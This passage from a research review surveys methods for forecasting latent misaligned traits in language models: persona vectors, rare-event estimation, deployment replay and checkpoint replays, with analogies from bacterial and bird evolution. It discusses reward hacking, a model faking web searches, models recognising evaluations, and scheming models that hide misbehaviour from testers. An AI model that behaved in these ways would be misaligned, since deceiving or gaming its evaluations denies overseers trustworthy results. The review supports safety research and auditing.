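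The original model's rate of misaligned answers was almost useless as a predictor by itself, with an AUROC of 0.410, slightly worse than guessing. The choice of dataset mattered more than either the model or the type of failure. If fine-tuning mostly amplified traits that the models already showed, the models with more misaligned answers at the start should have deteriorated more often, but they did not. This fits the view that the data favoured traits the models did not yet have. Chen and colleagues treat the 0.410 as the closest equivalent of Data2Behavior that they could run on closed models. But the original model's answers contain no information about the dataset, so the figure is weak evidence of how well Data2Behavior would do.

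The starting model affects which questions will draw misaligned answers after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues recorded activations on test questions before fine-tuning and used them to predict how harmless the answers to each question would be afterwards. The predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. But the same model gave different answers after training on different datasets, so its starting state did not determine the outcome on its own.

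A forecast is most useful if it helps a developer repair the data. Chen and colleagues used theirs to find and remove suspect examples from UltraChat, a real training dataset. Models trained on the filtered data usually did better on the multiple-choice tests, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

### Trait directions that form early in pretraining

Persona vectors are extracted from the model before fine-tuning, which can make it seem that the model always had the trait. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of these directions in OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published pretraining checkpoints. Because a model does not reliably follow instructions during pretraining, they gave it a description of a character called Alex, who was malicious in one version and kind in the other, and had it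 continue sentences such as one in which Alex finds a neighbour's lost wallet. They extracted directions for evil from the difference in activations between the two versions, and used the same method for sycophancy, impoliteness and humour.

The first directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed sooner, but earlier checkpoints could not write coherently enough for the method to work. The evil direction reached its full steering effect almost at once, while the humour direction had barely begun to have an effect by the end of pretraining.

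Directions from early checkpoints could also steer the finished chat model, though later ones generally had more effect. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated).

Post-training changed how strongly the model responded to steering. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the effect of the impoliteness direction. The effects of the evil and sycophancy directions fell after DPO, and a final stage of reinforcement learning made little further difference.

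The early directions also appeared in Apertus-8B, a multilingual model, at its first available checkpoint (1.4% of pretraining). Most of them could steer the finished chat model, but directions for evil had almost no effect on it if they came from before 13 trillion of the model's roughly 15 trillion training tokens. The evidence that these directions form early is therefore stronger than the evidence that early versions keep their influence.

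Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and later training "only tunes its volume". But whether a model has a harmful disposition depends on how strongly it expresses the trait. A model that learns from novels, news and history has to predict what cruel characters will do, and a direction that separates cruel characters from kind ones helps it do so. The model can use this direction to depict evil without being disposed to it. After pretraining, OLMo-3 showed almost none of the trait without steering, and its continuations of neutral prompts averaged 1.6 out of 100 for evil. Steering added about 13 points, which shows that the direction was already present and could affect the model's output.

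*Evil* can also correspond to several different directions. When the researchers extracted directions from descriptions, dialogues and stories, each could steer the model, but the cosine similarity between any two was below 0.5. A model may also have a direction that researchers fail to find. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that when the standard procedure could not extract a direction from a model, a persona vector from a related fine-tuned version could be used in its place.

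### Pretraining text about AI

Pretraining can shape a model's tendencies as well as the characters it can depict. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They removed most of this text for one model. For two others they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave either well or badly in high-stakes situations. They then described such situations to each model and offered it two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action:

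| Text about AI | Situations like those in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that training on text about misaligned AI makes a model misaligned. The rise also did not appear in other situations. Text about aligned AI had a much larger effect, which extended to other situations and persisted through further training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on this text then chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text and given the same further training.

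A forecast based only on starting tendencies would have been wrong about the model trained on extra text about misaligned AI. After further training, it chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. They trained only one model of each kind, and choosing between two described actions is a limited test of what a model would do. Extra text about aligned AI also did not protect models against emergent misalignment, so models that started with a better tendency could still develop a worse one when trained on later data.

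### Harmless data and a model's history

The same fine-tuning data can favour a trait in one model and not in another. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. After this training, neither model discouraged friendships in any of 100 test answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 harmless science explanations in Ducky's style. The models began urging users to let their friendships lapse, while models that had the same fine-tuning but had not been trained on the documents did not.

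Across three such characters, the second habit appeared in 23% to 93% of answers after fine-tuning on the first. In Qwen3.5-9B, the range was 49% to 93%, compared with at most 10% after fine-tuning on a similar but different habit, so fine-tuning in general was not the cause. Two habits could also be linked through a third. When other documents described a character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky, the model recommended whisky in 64% of answers after fine-tuning on the duck style, although no document mentioned both ducks and whisky.

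An auditor who read only the fine-tuning data would have found nothing wrong with it. Data2Behavior and the projection difference also use the model's activations, so they might have detected the link, but nobody has tested them on such a case.

The hostility to friendship was already a conditional trait rather than a prepared one, although it was absent from the first test and emerged with further training. Qwen3.5-9B discouraged friendships in 45% of answers when the researchers only instructed it to explain science like a rubber duck, without fine-tuning it on that style. A developer could run the same check before fine-tuning any model, by telling it to behave as the training data would teach it to and seeing what else changes.

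## Behavioural tests that forecast rare or later behaviour

Beigi and colleagues forecast widespread hacking by asking a coding model direct questions. Better behavioural tests might give early warning of other traits too. Since 2024, researchers have found several ways to measure behaviour too rare to appear in an ordinary evaluation.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a checkpoint gives no harmful answers in 1,000 samples. If its true rate of harmful answers is $p$ and the answers are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{1000}$. That probability falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.3%. After $n$ samples with no harmful answers, the bound is about $3/n$.

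Now suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000. The probability that the test reveals even one harmful answer is

$$1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.095$$

so the test will miss the trait about nine times in ten. If people then use the model ten million times, it will give about 1,000 harmful answers. To have a 95% chance of seeing one in advance, the developer would need about 30,000 samples.

A developer can collect that many short answers, but may not be able to run the same number of long agent tasks. At these rates, a grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would also produce ten false hits for every real one. Detecting a trait's growth between checkpoints takes more data than detecting the trait once. With 100,000 samples from each of two checkpoints, a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000 would produce about 10 and 20 hits, a difference that isn't statistically significant at the usual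 5% level. Yet a rare behaviour is most worrying when rewards are strengthening it, because it may then become common.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Grading one answer per prompt as harmful or harmless doesn't show how likely the prompt is to produce a harmful answer. That probability can be well above zero even if the sampled answer was harmless. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the prompt's elicitation probability. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities.

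Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. $Q(100)$ is roughly the highest value to expect among 100 prompts, and $Q(100{,}000)$ the highest among 100,000. To extrapolate from one to the other, the researchers convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that among the highest scores the share of prompts above $\psi$ often follows

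$$\log P(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

with $a$ negative. Setting the share to $1/n$ and converting back into probabilities gives

$$-\log Q(n) \approx e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and read off $Q(n)$ for a much larger $n$.

For example, suppose the highest elicitation probability is $10^{-8}$ among 100 prompts and $10^{-4}$ among 1,000. The exponent has halved, and the formula implies that it halves again with each further tenfold increase in prompts, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for 10,000 prompts and $10^{-1}$ for 100,000. A developer who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

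Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024. For misuse, they generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. For misaligned actions, they varied the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) and measured how often, in multiple-choice questions, the model chose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere.

The misuse experiments used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. Some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases,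 compared with 34% for the first method.

Most of these figures concern the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per substance, which can be calculated directly from the model's token probabilities. Real harmful answers can take many forms, so measuring their probability requires repeated sampling. A smaller experiment used repeated sampling to test forecasts of whether at least one prompt would produce harmful instructions more than half the time. The forecasts were correct in 75% of cases.

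The largest deployments in the study were about a thousand times larger than the tests, but still far smaller than the billions of prompts that popular chatbots receive. The method also assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so it can reveal a rare trait but will miss one that appears only under certain conditions, unless some test prompts come close to those conditions.

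These forecasts are about more use of the same model, not more training, but they could still help behavioural tests give a warning at an earlier training step. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability while a model is in use, and a developer could also track it across checkpoints. In the example above, the developer would see a rise from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$ long before the first harmful answer.

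### Replaying real conversations

Test prompts often differ from what users write. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's attempt to remove this difference. They take real conversations with an earlier model, delete the reply to one of the user's messages and everything after it, and have the new model write that reply. The rate of bad replies is their forecast of the new model's rate after release.

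The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and finalised the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the actual rates. The forecasts for the other two models were retrospective. Across all 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Where a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts on the same categories. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, partly because many of them did.

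The forecast was least accurate for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated and real software, not from changes in what users asked.

Realistic prompts also help with models that behave differently when tested. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of those from real use. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real use. Replaying conversations would therefore be more likely to reveal a trait that appears only when a model does not recognise that it is being tested. But replaying a million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million,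 and old conversations contain no examples of abilities that only the new model has.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating an event's probability from too few samples to observe it. They fed random text to small transformers with one to four layers and looked at how often the model would predict a particular token as the most likely next one. They chose tokens for which this probability was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, as measured with about 4.3 billion inputs. They then used each method to estimate the same probabilities, limited to about 65,000 runs of the model.

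Importance sampling makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. Instead of drawing inputs from the original distribution $p$, the researchers draw them from another distribution $q$ that favours the event, and calculate

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ causes the event}]$$

If $q$ makes every relevant input 1,000 times more likely, each hit counts as a thousandth of a hit. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would then occur about 100 times in 1,000 samples, and the estimate would still be about 1 in 10,000.

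The alternative, activation extrapolation, estimates an event's probability without having to find an instance of it. Wu and Hilton recorded activations on ordinary inputs, split each into two uncorrelated parts, and recombined parts from different inputs. With $n$ recorded activations this gives $n^2$ artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. They argue for this approach with the example of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input with a given output. Treating the function as random still makes it easy to estimate how often that output occurs. A model's worst behaviour might similarly have a trigger that is impractical to find. In their experiments, however, importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both were more accurate than ordinary sampling.

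Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the experiment and found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as zero, while recombining activations tended to overestimate it. Their own method, which moves through activation space towards the target in stages, gave estimates that were less biased but varied more from token to token. An auditor who would rather have a false alarm than miss a catastrophe might still prefer recombining activations. Methods that use no samples are less developed. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports success with simple, untrained networks.

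Other successors studied whole answers instead of single tokens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking only one answer per prompt can miss requests that sometimes produce harmful answers. The researchers gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

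They then used steering to make harmful answers more common and importance sampling to correct the estimates. This reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20, making it practical to test many wordings of the same request. Ordinary paraphrases could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but the worst of 25 paraphrases raised it to 19%. Trying a few rewordings would have been much more informative than sampling the original question a thousand times.

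To estimate the probability of a rare event, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, adjust a model's weights until the event becomes common. The method needs no initial examples of the event. For events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, such as a particular token appearing, they report that it is on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. They used models with up to 2.6 billion weights because checking such estimates takes an enormous number of samples.

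Most of these methods need access to the model's weights or activations, so they aren't purely behavioural. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural and internal evidence. Its method starts many answers with the original model, pauses at intervals, and uses the model's activations to group the partial answers. It then copies answers in sparsely filled groups, drops some from crowded ones, and adjusts the weight of each so that the total probability stays correct. If the activations are uninformative, the method becomes less efficient but its estimate remains unbiased. An internal signal is therefore much safer in this role than as an alarm, where a misleading signal leads to wrong conclusions. For developers without access to weights or activations, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language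 Models* (2026) approaches a rare event through a series of less rare events of increasing severity, and multiplies the probabilities of moving from each to the next.

A method that makes bad behaviour more common may produce examples unlike those that occur naturally. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) generated a billion answers with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, to collect real examples of rare behaviours such as swearing or switching to another language. They then checked whether methods that use less computation produced similar examples. No method produced representative examples with little computation. Instructing the model to show the behaviour took little computation, but the results remained unrepresentative however much more the researchers used. Fine-tuning on real examples eventually did better, after about a million runs of the model, most of them needed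 to find the examples. A developer who provokes a trait may therefore learn little about how the model would show it unprompted.

### Hallucination before malice

Another approach is to watch for a milder behaviour that tends to appear before a more serious one. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) tracked hallucination, the tendency to make things up, alongside malice. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in six runs, one for each of the clean, mildly flawed and strongly flawed versions of medical and mathematical data. They saved a checkpoint every two steps, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for each trait.

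In the medical runs with flawed data, hallucination rose almost immediately and malice followed. Park and colleagues put the lead at 18 to 22 checkpoints and call hallucination a "canary in the coal mine". The exact lead is uncertain because their figures conflict. At two steps per checkpoint, the lead would be 36 to 44 steps, but they also report that hallucination rose from step 2 and malice from steps 14 to 16, a gap of only 12 to 14 steps. The lead probably depends on which points on the two curves one compares.

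In mathematics, hallucination scores rose above 60 while malice stayed near zero. The signal therefore predicted malice correctly for one subject and incorrectly for the other. Other maths data may give a different result, since wrong maths answers made models more malicious and more prone to hallucinate in Anthropic's persona vector experiments.

Hallucination may have appeared before malice because the hallucination score partly measures how well the model has learned its training task, which is to give false medical answers. Malice is an unintended generalisation from that task. OpenAI saw the same order in its mixture experiment, where the tendency to write insecure code rose before broader misalignment did. If this explanation is right, hallucination would give no warning of malice that developed from other training, such as training on truthful but callous advice.

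Six runs on one small model are too few to estimate how often the alarm would be false in ordinary fine-tuning, where most rises in hallucination presumably have nothing to do with malice. Park and colleagues also didn't test whether stopping training at the warning prevents the trait from appearing later. However, a false alarm here would waste less effort than most, because a developer would want to know about a rise in hallucination anyway.

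### Outside assessors and the training record

All these tests rely on a trait appearing in some measurable share of answers, which would not happen if a model deliberately hid its misbehaviour. A July 2026 proposal would therefore have outside assessors examine the training run as well as the finished model. Its proponents, who plan to do such assessments themselves, are mainly worried about scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

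A scheming model could pass every test of the finished version if it judged well when to misbehave and its written reasoning did not reveal the scheming. Proponents of testing during training expect neither to be true earlier on. A model that has only begun to game its training must still work out how to do it, probably in its written reasoning, and it will sometimes misbehave when someone is watching. Training then penalises the misbehaviour that gets caught, which may leave a model that misbehaves only when it is confident of getting away with it. Pressure to keep reasoning short can also remove the revealing passages. Testers could then hardly reproduce the circumstances in which the model misbehaves, because they would have to convince a capable model that nobody was checking. Since the behaviour would appear before it became hidden, the best time to test for it would be the middle of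 training.

The least intrusive form of assessment is to run tests on intermediate checkpoints. Assessors with more access would also read the training data, the model's training transcripts and the reward signals. From these they can learn whether training rewarded the suspect behaviour, which they can't learn from testing a checkpoint. They can also find a hidden trigger, such as a phrase that unlocks sabotage, which would be very hard to guess from the finished model but would have to appear somewhere in the data. Assessors would also review how the developer responded to earlier warnings, because a developer who keeps retraining until the warnings stop may only be selecting for a model that doesn't produce them.

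One objection to testing checkpoints is that only the finished model can harm users. If a checkpoint used racial slurs and the released model does not, the checkpoint's behaviour hardly matters. Proponents accept this for any trait that is easy to test for in the finished model, so their case rests on traits that are easier to detect during training. They think it only somewhat more likely than not that scheming is one of these. Scheming might never become visible, or it might remain detectable in the finished model, and in either case access to checkpoints would add little.

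Assessors also have no confirmed example of a competent schemer emerging in ordinary training, so they can't check whether their methods would catch one. They need access to real training runs to develop better methods, but developers have little reason to grant it until the methods are good. Access also puts developers' secrets at risk. A developer can keep bulk data on its own machines and limit what leaves them, but it can't make an assessor forget a valuable training technique. The proponents suggest starting with old training runs, or with only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. The second option would also be a good test of the internal signals, because assessors could check whether any of them changed before the behaviour did.

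## Bacteria and birds: selected traits that could not yet be seen

Biologists studying bacteria and birds have also had to work out whether a trait existed before anyone could observe it. Some of their methods would work on a model in training, and can distinguish possibilities that look the same in an ordinary behavioural test.

### Bacteria that survived a virus

When researchers spread a hundred million bacteria over a plate covered with a virus that kills them, a few often survive and grow into colonies. Their descendants resist the virus, even after many generations without it. In the early 1940s, biologists disagreed about how this resistance arose. Some thought contact with the virus made a few bacteria resistant. Others thought a few were already resistant because of mutations, which are chance changes in what an organism inherits, and that the virus only killed the rest.

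Testing individual bacteria could not settle this. The only way to recognise a resistant one was to expose it to the virus, and on the first view the exposure created the resistance, much as touching the electric fence switches it on in the discussion of finkish dispositions. Testing the survivors' descendants did not help either, because both views predicted that they would be resistant.

Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, got round the problem by comparing cultures that had grown separately, a method now called the fluctuation test. They started each culture with only 50 to 500 bacteria, let it grow to a hundred million or more, and counted how many survived the virus.

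If contact creates resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving, whatever its ancestry. The number of survivors per culture should then follow a Poisson distribution, which describes rare, independent events. Its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals its mean. With a mean of 11, nearly all the cultures would have between 4 and 18 survivors.

If resistance comes from mutations, the number of survivors in a culture depends on when the mutations happen. A mutation ten divisions before the test produces 2¹⁰ = 1,024 resistant bacteria, while one just before the test produces only one. Early mutations are unlikely because a young culture contains few bacteria, so most cultures should have few or no survivors and an occasional culture should have a great many.

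To check that the counting itself was reliable, Luria and Delbrück also took several samples from a single culture. The table compares one of these checks with two of the main experiments:

| What they compared | Mean number of resistant bacteria | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 samples from one culture | 16.7 | 15 |
| 20 separate cultures | 11.35 | 694 |
| 87 separate cultures | 28.6 | 6,431 |

Samples from one culture varied about as much as a Poisson distribution predicts, but separate cultures varied far more. Of the 20 cultures, 11 had no resistant bacteria, six had 1 to 6, and the other three had 35, 64 and 107. In the larger experiment, 29 of the 87 cultures had none. If contact with the virus had created the resistance, the chance of finding none in a given culture would have been $e^{-28.6}$, or less than one in a trillion.

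Luria and Delbrück concluded that the resistance came from a heritable change that occurred independently of the virus. They also estimated how often it occurred. If a culture has $m$ mutations on average, the share of cultures with none is $e^{-m}$. In their experiment that share was a third, so $m$ was about 1.1, from which they calculated a rate of about 3 mutations per billion bacteria per division.

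The result did not show whether the mutants were fully resistant from the start or had inherited a predisposition that contact with the virus turned into full resistance. Luria and Delbrück thought the first more probable. They were also right not to generalise to all bacteria, since some acquire heritable immunity by storing fragments of a virus's DNA. Greenspan and Kukan (2024) point out in *The Luria-Delbrück Fluctuation Test* that a different strain might have given results that were harder to interpret.

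### Repeating a training stage with many seeds

A few bacteria in the culture were already resistant before the test. The nearest equivalent in a model is a rare trait, but here the rarity is within a single model, which has a small probability of showing the behaviour each time it answers.

The logic of the fluctuation test could still help with models. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on example answers and then trains it with reinforcement learning, during which it starts to exploit its tests. To find out whether chance events in the fine-tuning had already inclined the model towards this, the developer could repeat the fine-tuning 20 times with different random seeds, which set details such as the order of the examples. They would then put each of the 20 models through the same reinforcement learning five times, again with different seeds.

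If some of the 20 models start hacking early in all five runs and others start late in all five, the difference between them arose during fine-tuning. If the five runs from one model vary as much as runs from different models, there is no sign of such a difference. Each model needs repeated runs, just as Luria and Delbrück needed several samples from one culture. Reinforcement learning can amplify one lucky early hack, much as growth amplifies one early mutation, so wide variation alone would not show which stage was responsible.

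This design can find only differences that arise by chance. If fine-tuning gave all 20 models the same inclination, the developer would need to compare them with models that had skipped the fine-tuning. Chance clearly matters, since three of the models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code became misaligned in only one of their two runs. But two runs per model are too few to measure how much it matters, and they do not separate the effects of chance at different stages of training.

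### Bacteria that took 31,000 generations to use citrate

In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid, where it grows back over six or seven generations. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample, which they can later revive. The liquid contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and about 12 times as much citrate, which *E. coli* can't take in when oxygen is present.

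A bacterium that could use the citrate would have a large food supply to itself, so the environment favoured this trait from the start. Yet the trait took about 31,000 generations to appear, and it appeared in only one population. The other 11 still had not evolved it after 30 years, according to *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018).

One possible explanation was a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time. The other was a more ordinary mutation that could produce the trait only in bacteria that already had certain earlier mutations. Blount, Borland and Lenski tested these explanations in 2008 by reviving bacteria from different points in the population's history and giving them another chance to evolve the trait. If the first explanation were right, bacteria from any generation should have been about equally likely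 to evolve it.

The researchers used 270 clones, each descended from a single bacterium. Thirteen produced a total of 17 new citrate-using mutants, and all 13 came from generation 20,000 or later. The ancestor and the clones from the first 15,000 generations produced none, even though the researchers tested more than 17 trillion of their cells. Something had therefore changed in the population more than 10,000 generations before the trait appeared.

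### What the earlier mutations did

Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) sequenced the DNA of 29 clones to investigate the change. In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, they divide the trait's evolution into three stages: potentiation, in which earlier mutations make the trait possible; actualization, in which a further mutation produces it; and refinement, in which later mutations make it effective.

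Actualization was the easiest to identify. *E. coli* has a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is normally inactive when oxygen is present. In one bacterium, a copying error duplicated a short stretch of DNA and placed a copy of the gene beside a promoter, a sequence that switches genes on, that works when oxygen is present. When the researchers built the same arrangement into a related bacterium that could not use citrate, it gained the trait.

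At first the trait was almost useless. The engineered bacteria took more than 60 hours to start growing on citrate after the glucose ran out, but in the main experiment the next transfer came after only 24 hours. They still had a competitive advantage of about 1%. More copies of the new arrangement then strengthened the trait, and the population grew several-fold after generation 33,000. Someone who watched only the population's size would have noticed the trait at least 1,500 generations after it appeared.

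Potentiation was harder to study because the earlier mutations had no known effect that researchers could screen for. The only way to find out whether a clone was prepared was to let it evolve again. By generation 20,000 the population had split into three branches, and the replays had succeeded with clones from all of them:

| Branch | Clones tested | Clones that evolved citrate use |
|---|---|---|
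| The branch that later evolved the trait | 37 | 8 |
| Second branch | 97 | 2 |
| Third branch | 55 | 2 |

A difference this large between the first branch and the others would arise by chance only about 3 times in 10,000. Blount and colleagues infer that at least two preparatory mutations occurred, one before the branches separated and another in the successful branch.

These mutations might have made the trait work better once it appeared, or only made the decisive copying error more likely. To find out, Blount and colleagues gave many copies of the new gene arrangement to the ancestor and to a clone from each branch. All four could then grow on citrate, but only the clone from the successful branch did so quickly and reliably. The earlier mutations had therefore changed how well the new arrangement worked. The mutants from the replays had also activated the gene through several different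 kinds of mutation, which counts against the idea that the earlier mutations favoured one particular error. The researchers did not identify those earlier mutations. They had a plausible candidate but could not move it between strains to test it.

### Replaying training from saved checkpoints

By generation 20,000, citrate use was a prepared trait. No bacterium could yet grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen, but some needed fewer further changes to do so. Even so, preparation may be a poor predictor of whether a trait will appear. Even in the best-prepared branch, 29 of the 37 clones never produced the trait in the replays, and the other two branches coexisted with it for more than 10,000 generations without evolving the trait. A monitor that detected the preparation perfectly and treated it as a forecast would have raised mostly false alarms.

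Current performance can also be a poor guide to later success. In *Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues revived four clones from another frozen sample of Lenski's experiment. The two whose mutations eventually took over the population were at first worse competitors than the two whose mutations died out. Replays of their evolution suggested that the eventual winners had more potential for further adaptation. Similarly, a test of present behaviour could rank two model checkpoints in the opposite order from a test of their later behaviour.

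Researchers could run the corresponding experiment on a model by restarting training from a series of saved checkpoints. They would use the same data and several seeds for each checkpoint, and count the steps until the trait appeared. Suppose checkpoints from the first 200 steps all needed about 150 more steps, while those from step 250 onwards needed about 40. The preparatory change would then lie between steps 200 and 250, and researchers could look there for an internal signal.

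Beigi and colleagues did part of this. They switched a coding model back to exploitable tests, and hacking became common again in 22 steps instead of 164. But that model had learned to hack before its retraining. Restarting training from checkpoints saved before the first hacks would show when the preparation began.

The work on the bacteria suggests a control for such an experiment. Later clones might have evolved citrate use more readily because they mutated more often in general. The successful branch did acquire a mutation that raised its mutation rate, but only after it could use citrate, so that mutation does not explain the replay results. Researchers should check whether a model's later checkpoints also learn unrelated behaviours faster. If they do, the shorter training time is weak evidence that the model was prepared for one trait in particular.

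### Birds that got thinner while selection favoured the opposite

A trait can also become stronger in a population's genes while the animals themselves show less of it. The usual starting point for explaining this is the breeder's equation, which predicts how much selection will change the average of a trait in one generation:

$$R = h^2 S$$

The selection differential $S$ is the average trait value of the individuals that survive to breed minus that of the whole population before selection. Morrissey and colleagues (2012) define the heritability $h^2$ as the share of the total variance between individuals that comes from genetic differences parents reliably pass on. The response $R$ is the predicted change in the population's average trait value from one generation to the next.

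Suppose the birds in a wood have an average condition score of 100, with higher scores for birds that are heavier for their size. Those that survive to breed average 108, so $S$ is 8. If the heritability is 0.25, then $R = 0.25 \times 8 = 2$, and their offspring should average 102. The offspring inherit only a quarter of their parents' advantage because the rest came from circumstances such as a good feeding site. LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* derives the equation from how closely offspring resemble the average of their two parents.

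The prediction of 102 assumes that the environment stays the same. If food becomes scarce and every young bird scores 5 points lower than it otherwise would, the observed average is 97. The total change is the genetic response plus the environmental effect:

$$2 + (-5) = -3$$

Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that selection had failed, or that it had favoured thinner birds.

In 2001, Merilä, Kruuk and Sheldon reported that the average condition of a wild population of collared flycatchers had declined over the years, even though birds in better condition consistently left more offspring and condition was partly heritable. To look for a hidden genetic change, they estimated each bird's breeding value, the heritable contribution of its genes to its condition. They used a statistical method called an animal model, which combines measurements of the birds with their family tree.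 Relatives share genes but may grow up in different years, so comparing them helps to separate the effects of genes from those of good and bad years.

The average breeding value had risen while the average condition fell. Warmer springs had reduced the number of caterpillars, the nestlings' main food, and *Adaptation to a novel family environment involves both apparent and cryptic phenotypic changes* reports that this shortage was the likely cause of the mismatch. Biologists call this cryptic evolution, in which a change in the environment masks a genetic change in the same trait. A trait under strong selection can also look constant if the two effects cancel out.

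The evidence is less direct than in the bacterial experiments. Nobody raised birds from the earlier and later years on the same food, so the result depends on how well the statistical model separated genes from environment.

### Changing the test conditions

The flycatchers' genetic improvement resembles a conditional trait because it was masked. With the earlier food supply, the later birds would have been in better condition than their ancestors. If a developer changed the test conditions during training, the change could mask a model's improvement or deterioration in the same way.

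For example, suppose that a developer tests the checkpoint from step 300, writes a stricter system prompt, and then tests the checkpoint from step 400 with the new prompt. Harmful answers have fallen from 5% to 3%, which looks like progress. Testing both checkpoints with both prompts might give a different picture:

| Checkpoint | Old system prompt | Stricter system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Step 300 | 5% | 1% |
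| Step 400 | 9% | 3% |

The model has become more harmful under either prompt, and the stricter prompt has hidden the change. Biologists could not collect the equivalent data for the flycatchers without bringing back the earlier birds or the earlier springs. A developer can collect the data in an afternoon, and needs no statistical model to separate the effect of the change in the AI model from the effect of the change in prompt.

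Researchers have already exposed hidden traits in models by changing the conditions, as Dubiński and colleagues did with their Python instruction, but they had to guess well which condition to change. Checking whether a new prompt is masking a change takes less guesswork, because the developer knows what has changed since the last test. For this check, the developer needs to keep the old system prompts, filters and grading instructions along with the old weights.

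## Where training resembles natural selection and where it does not

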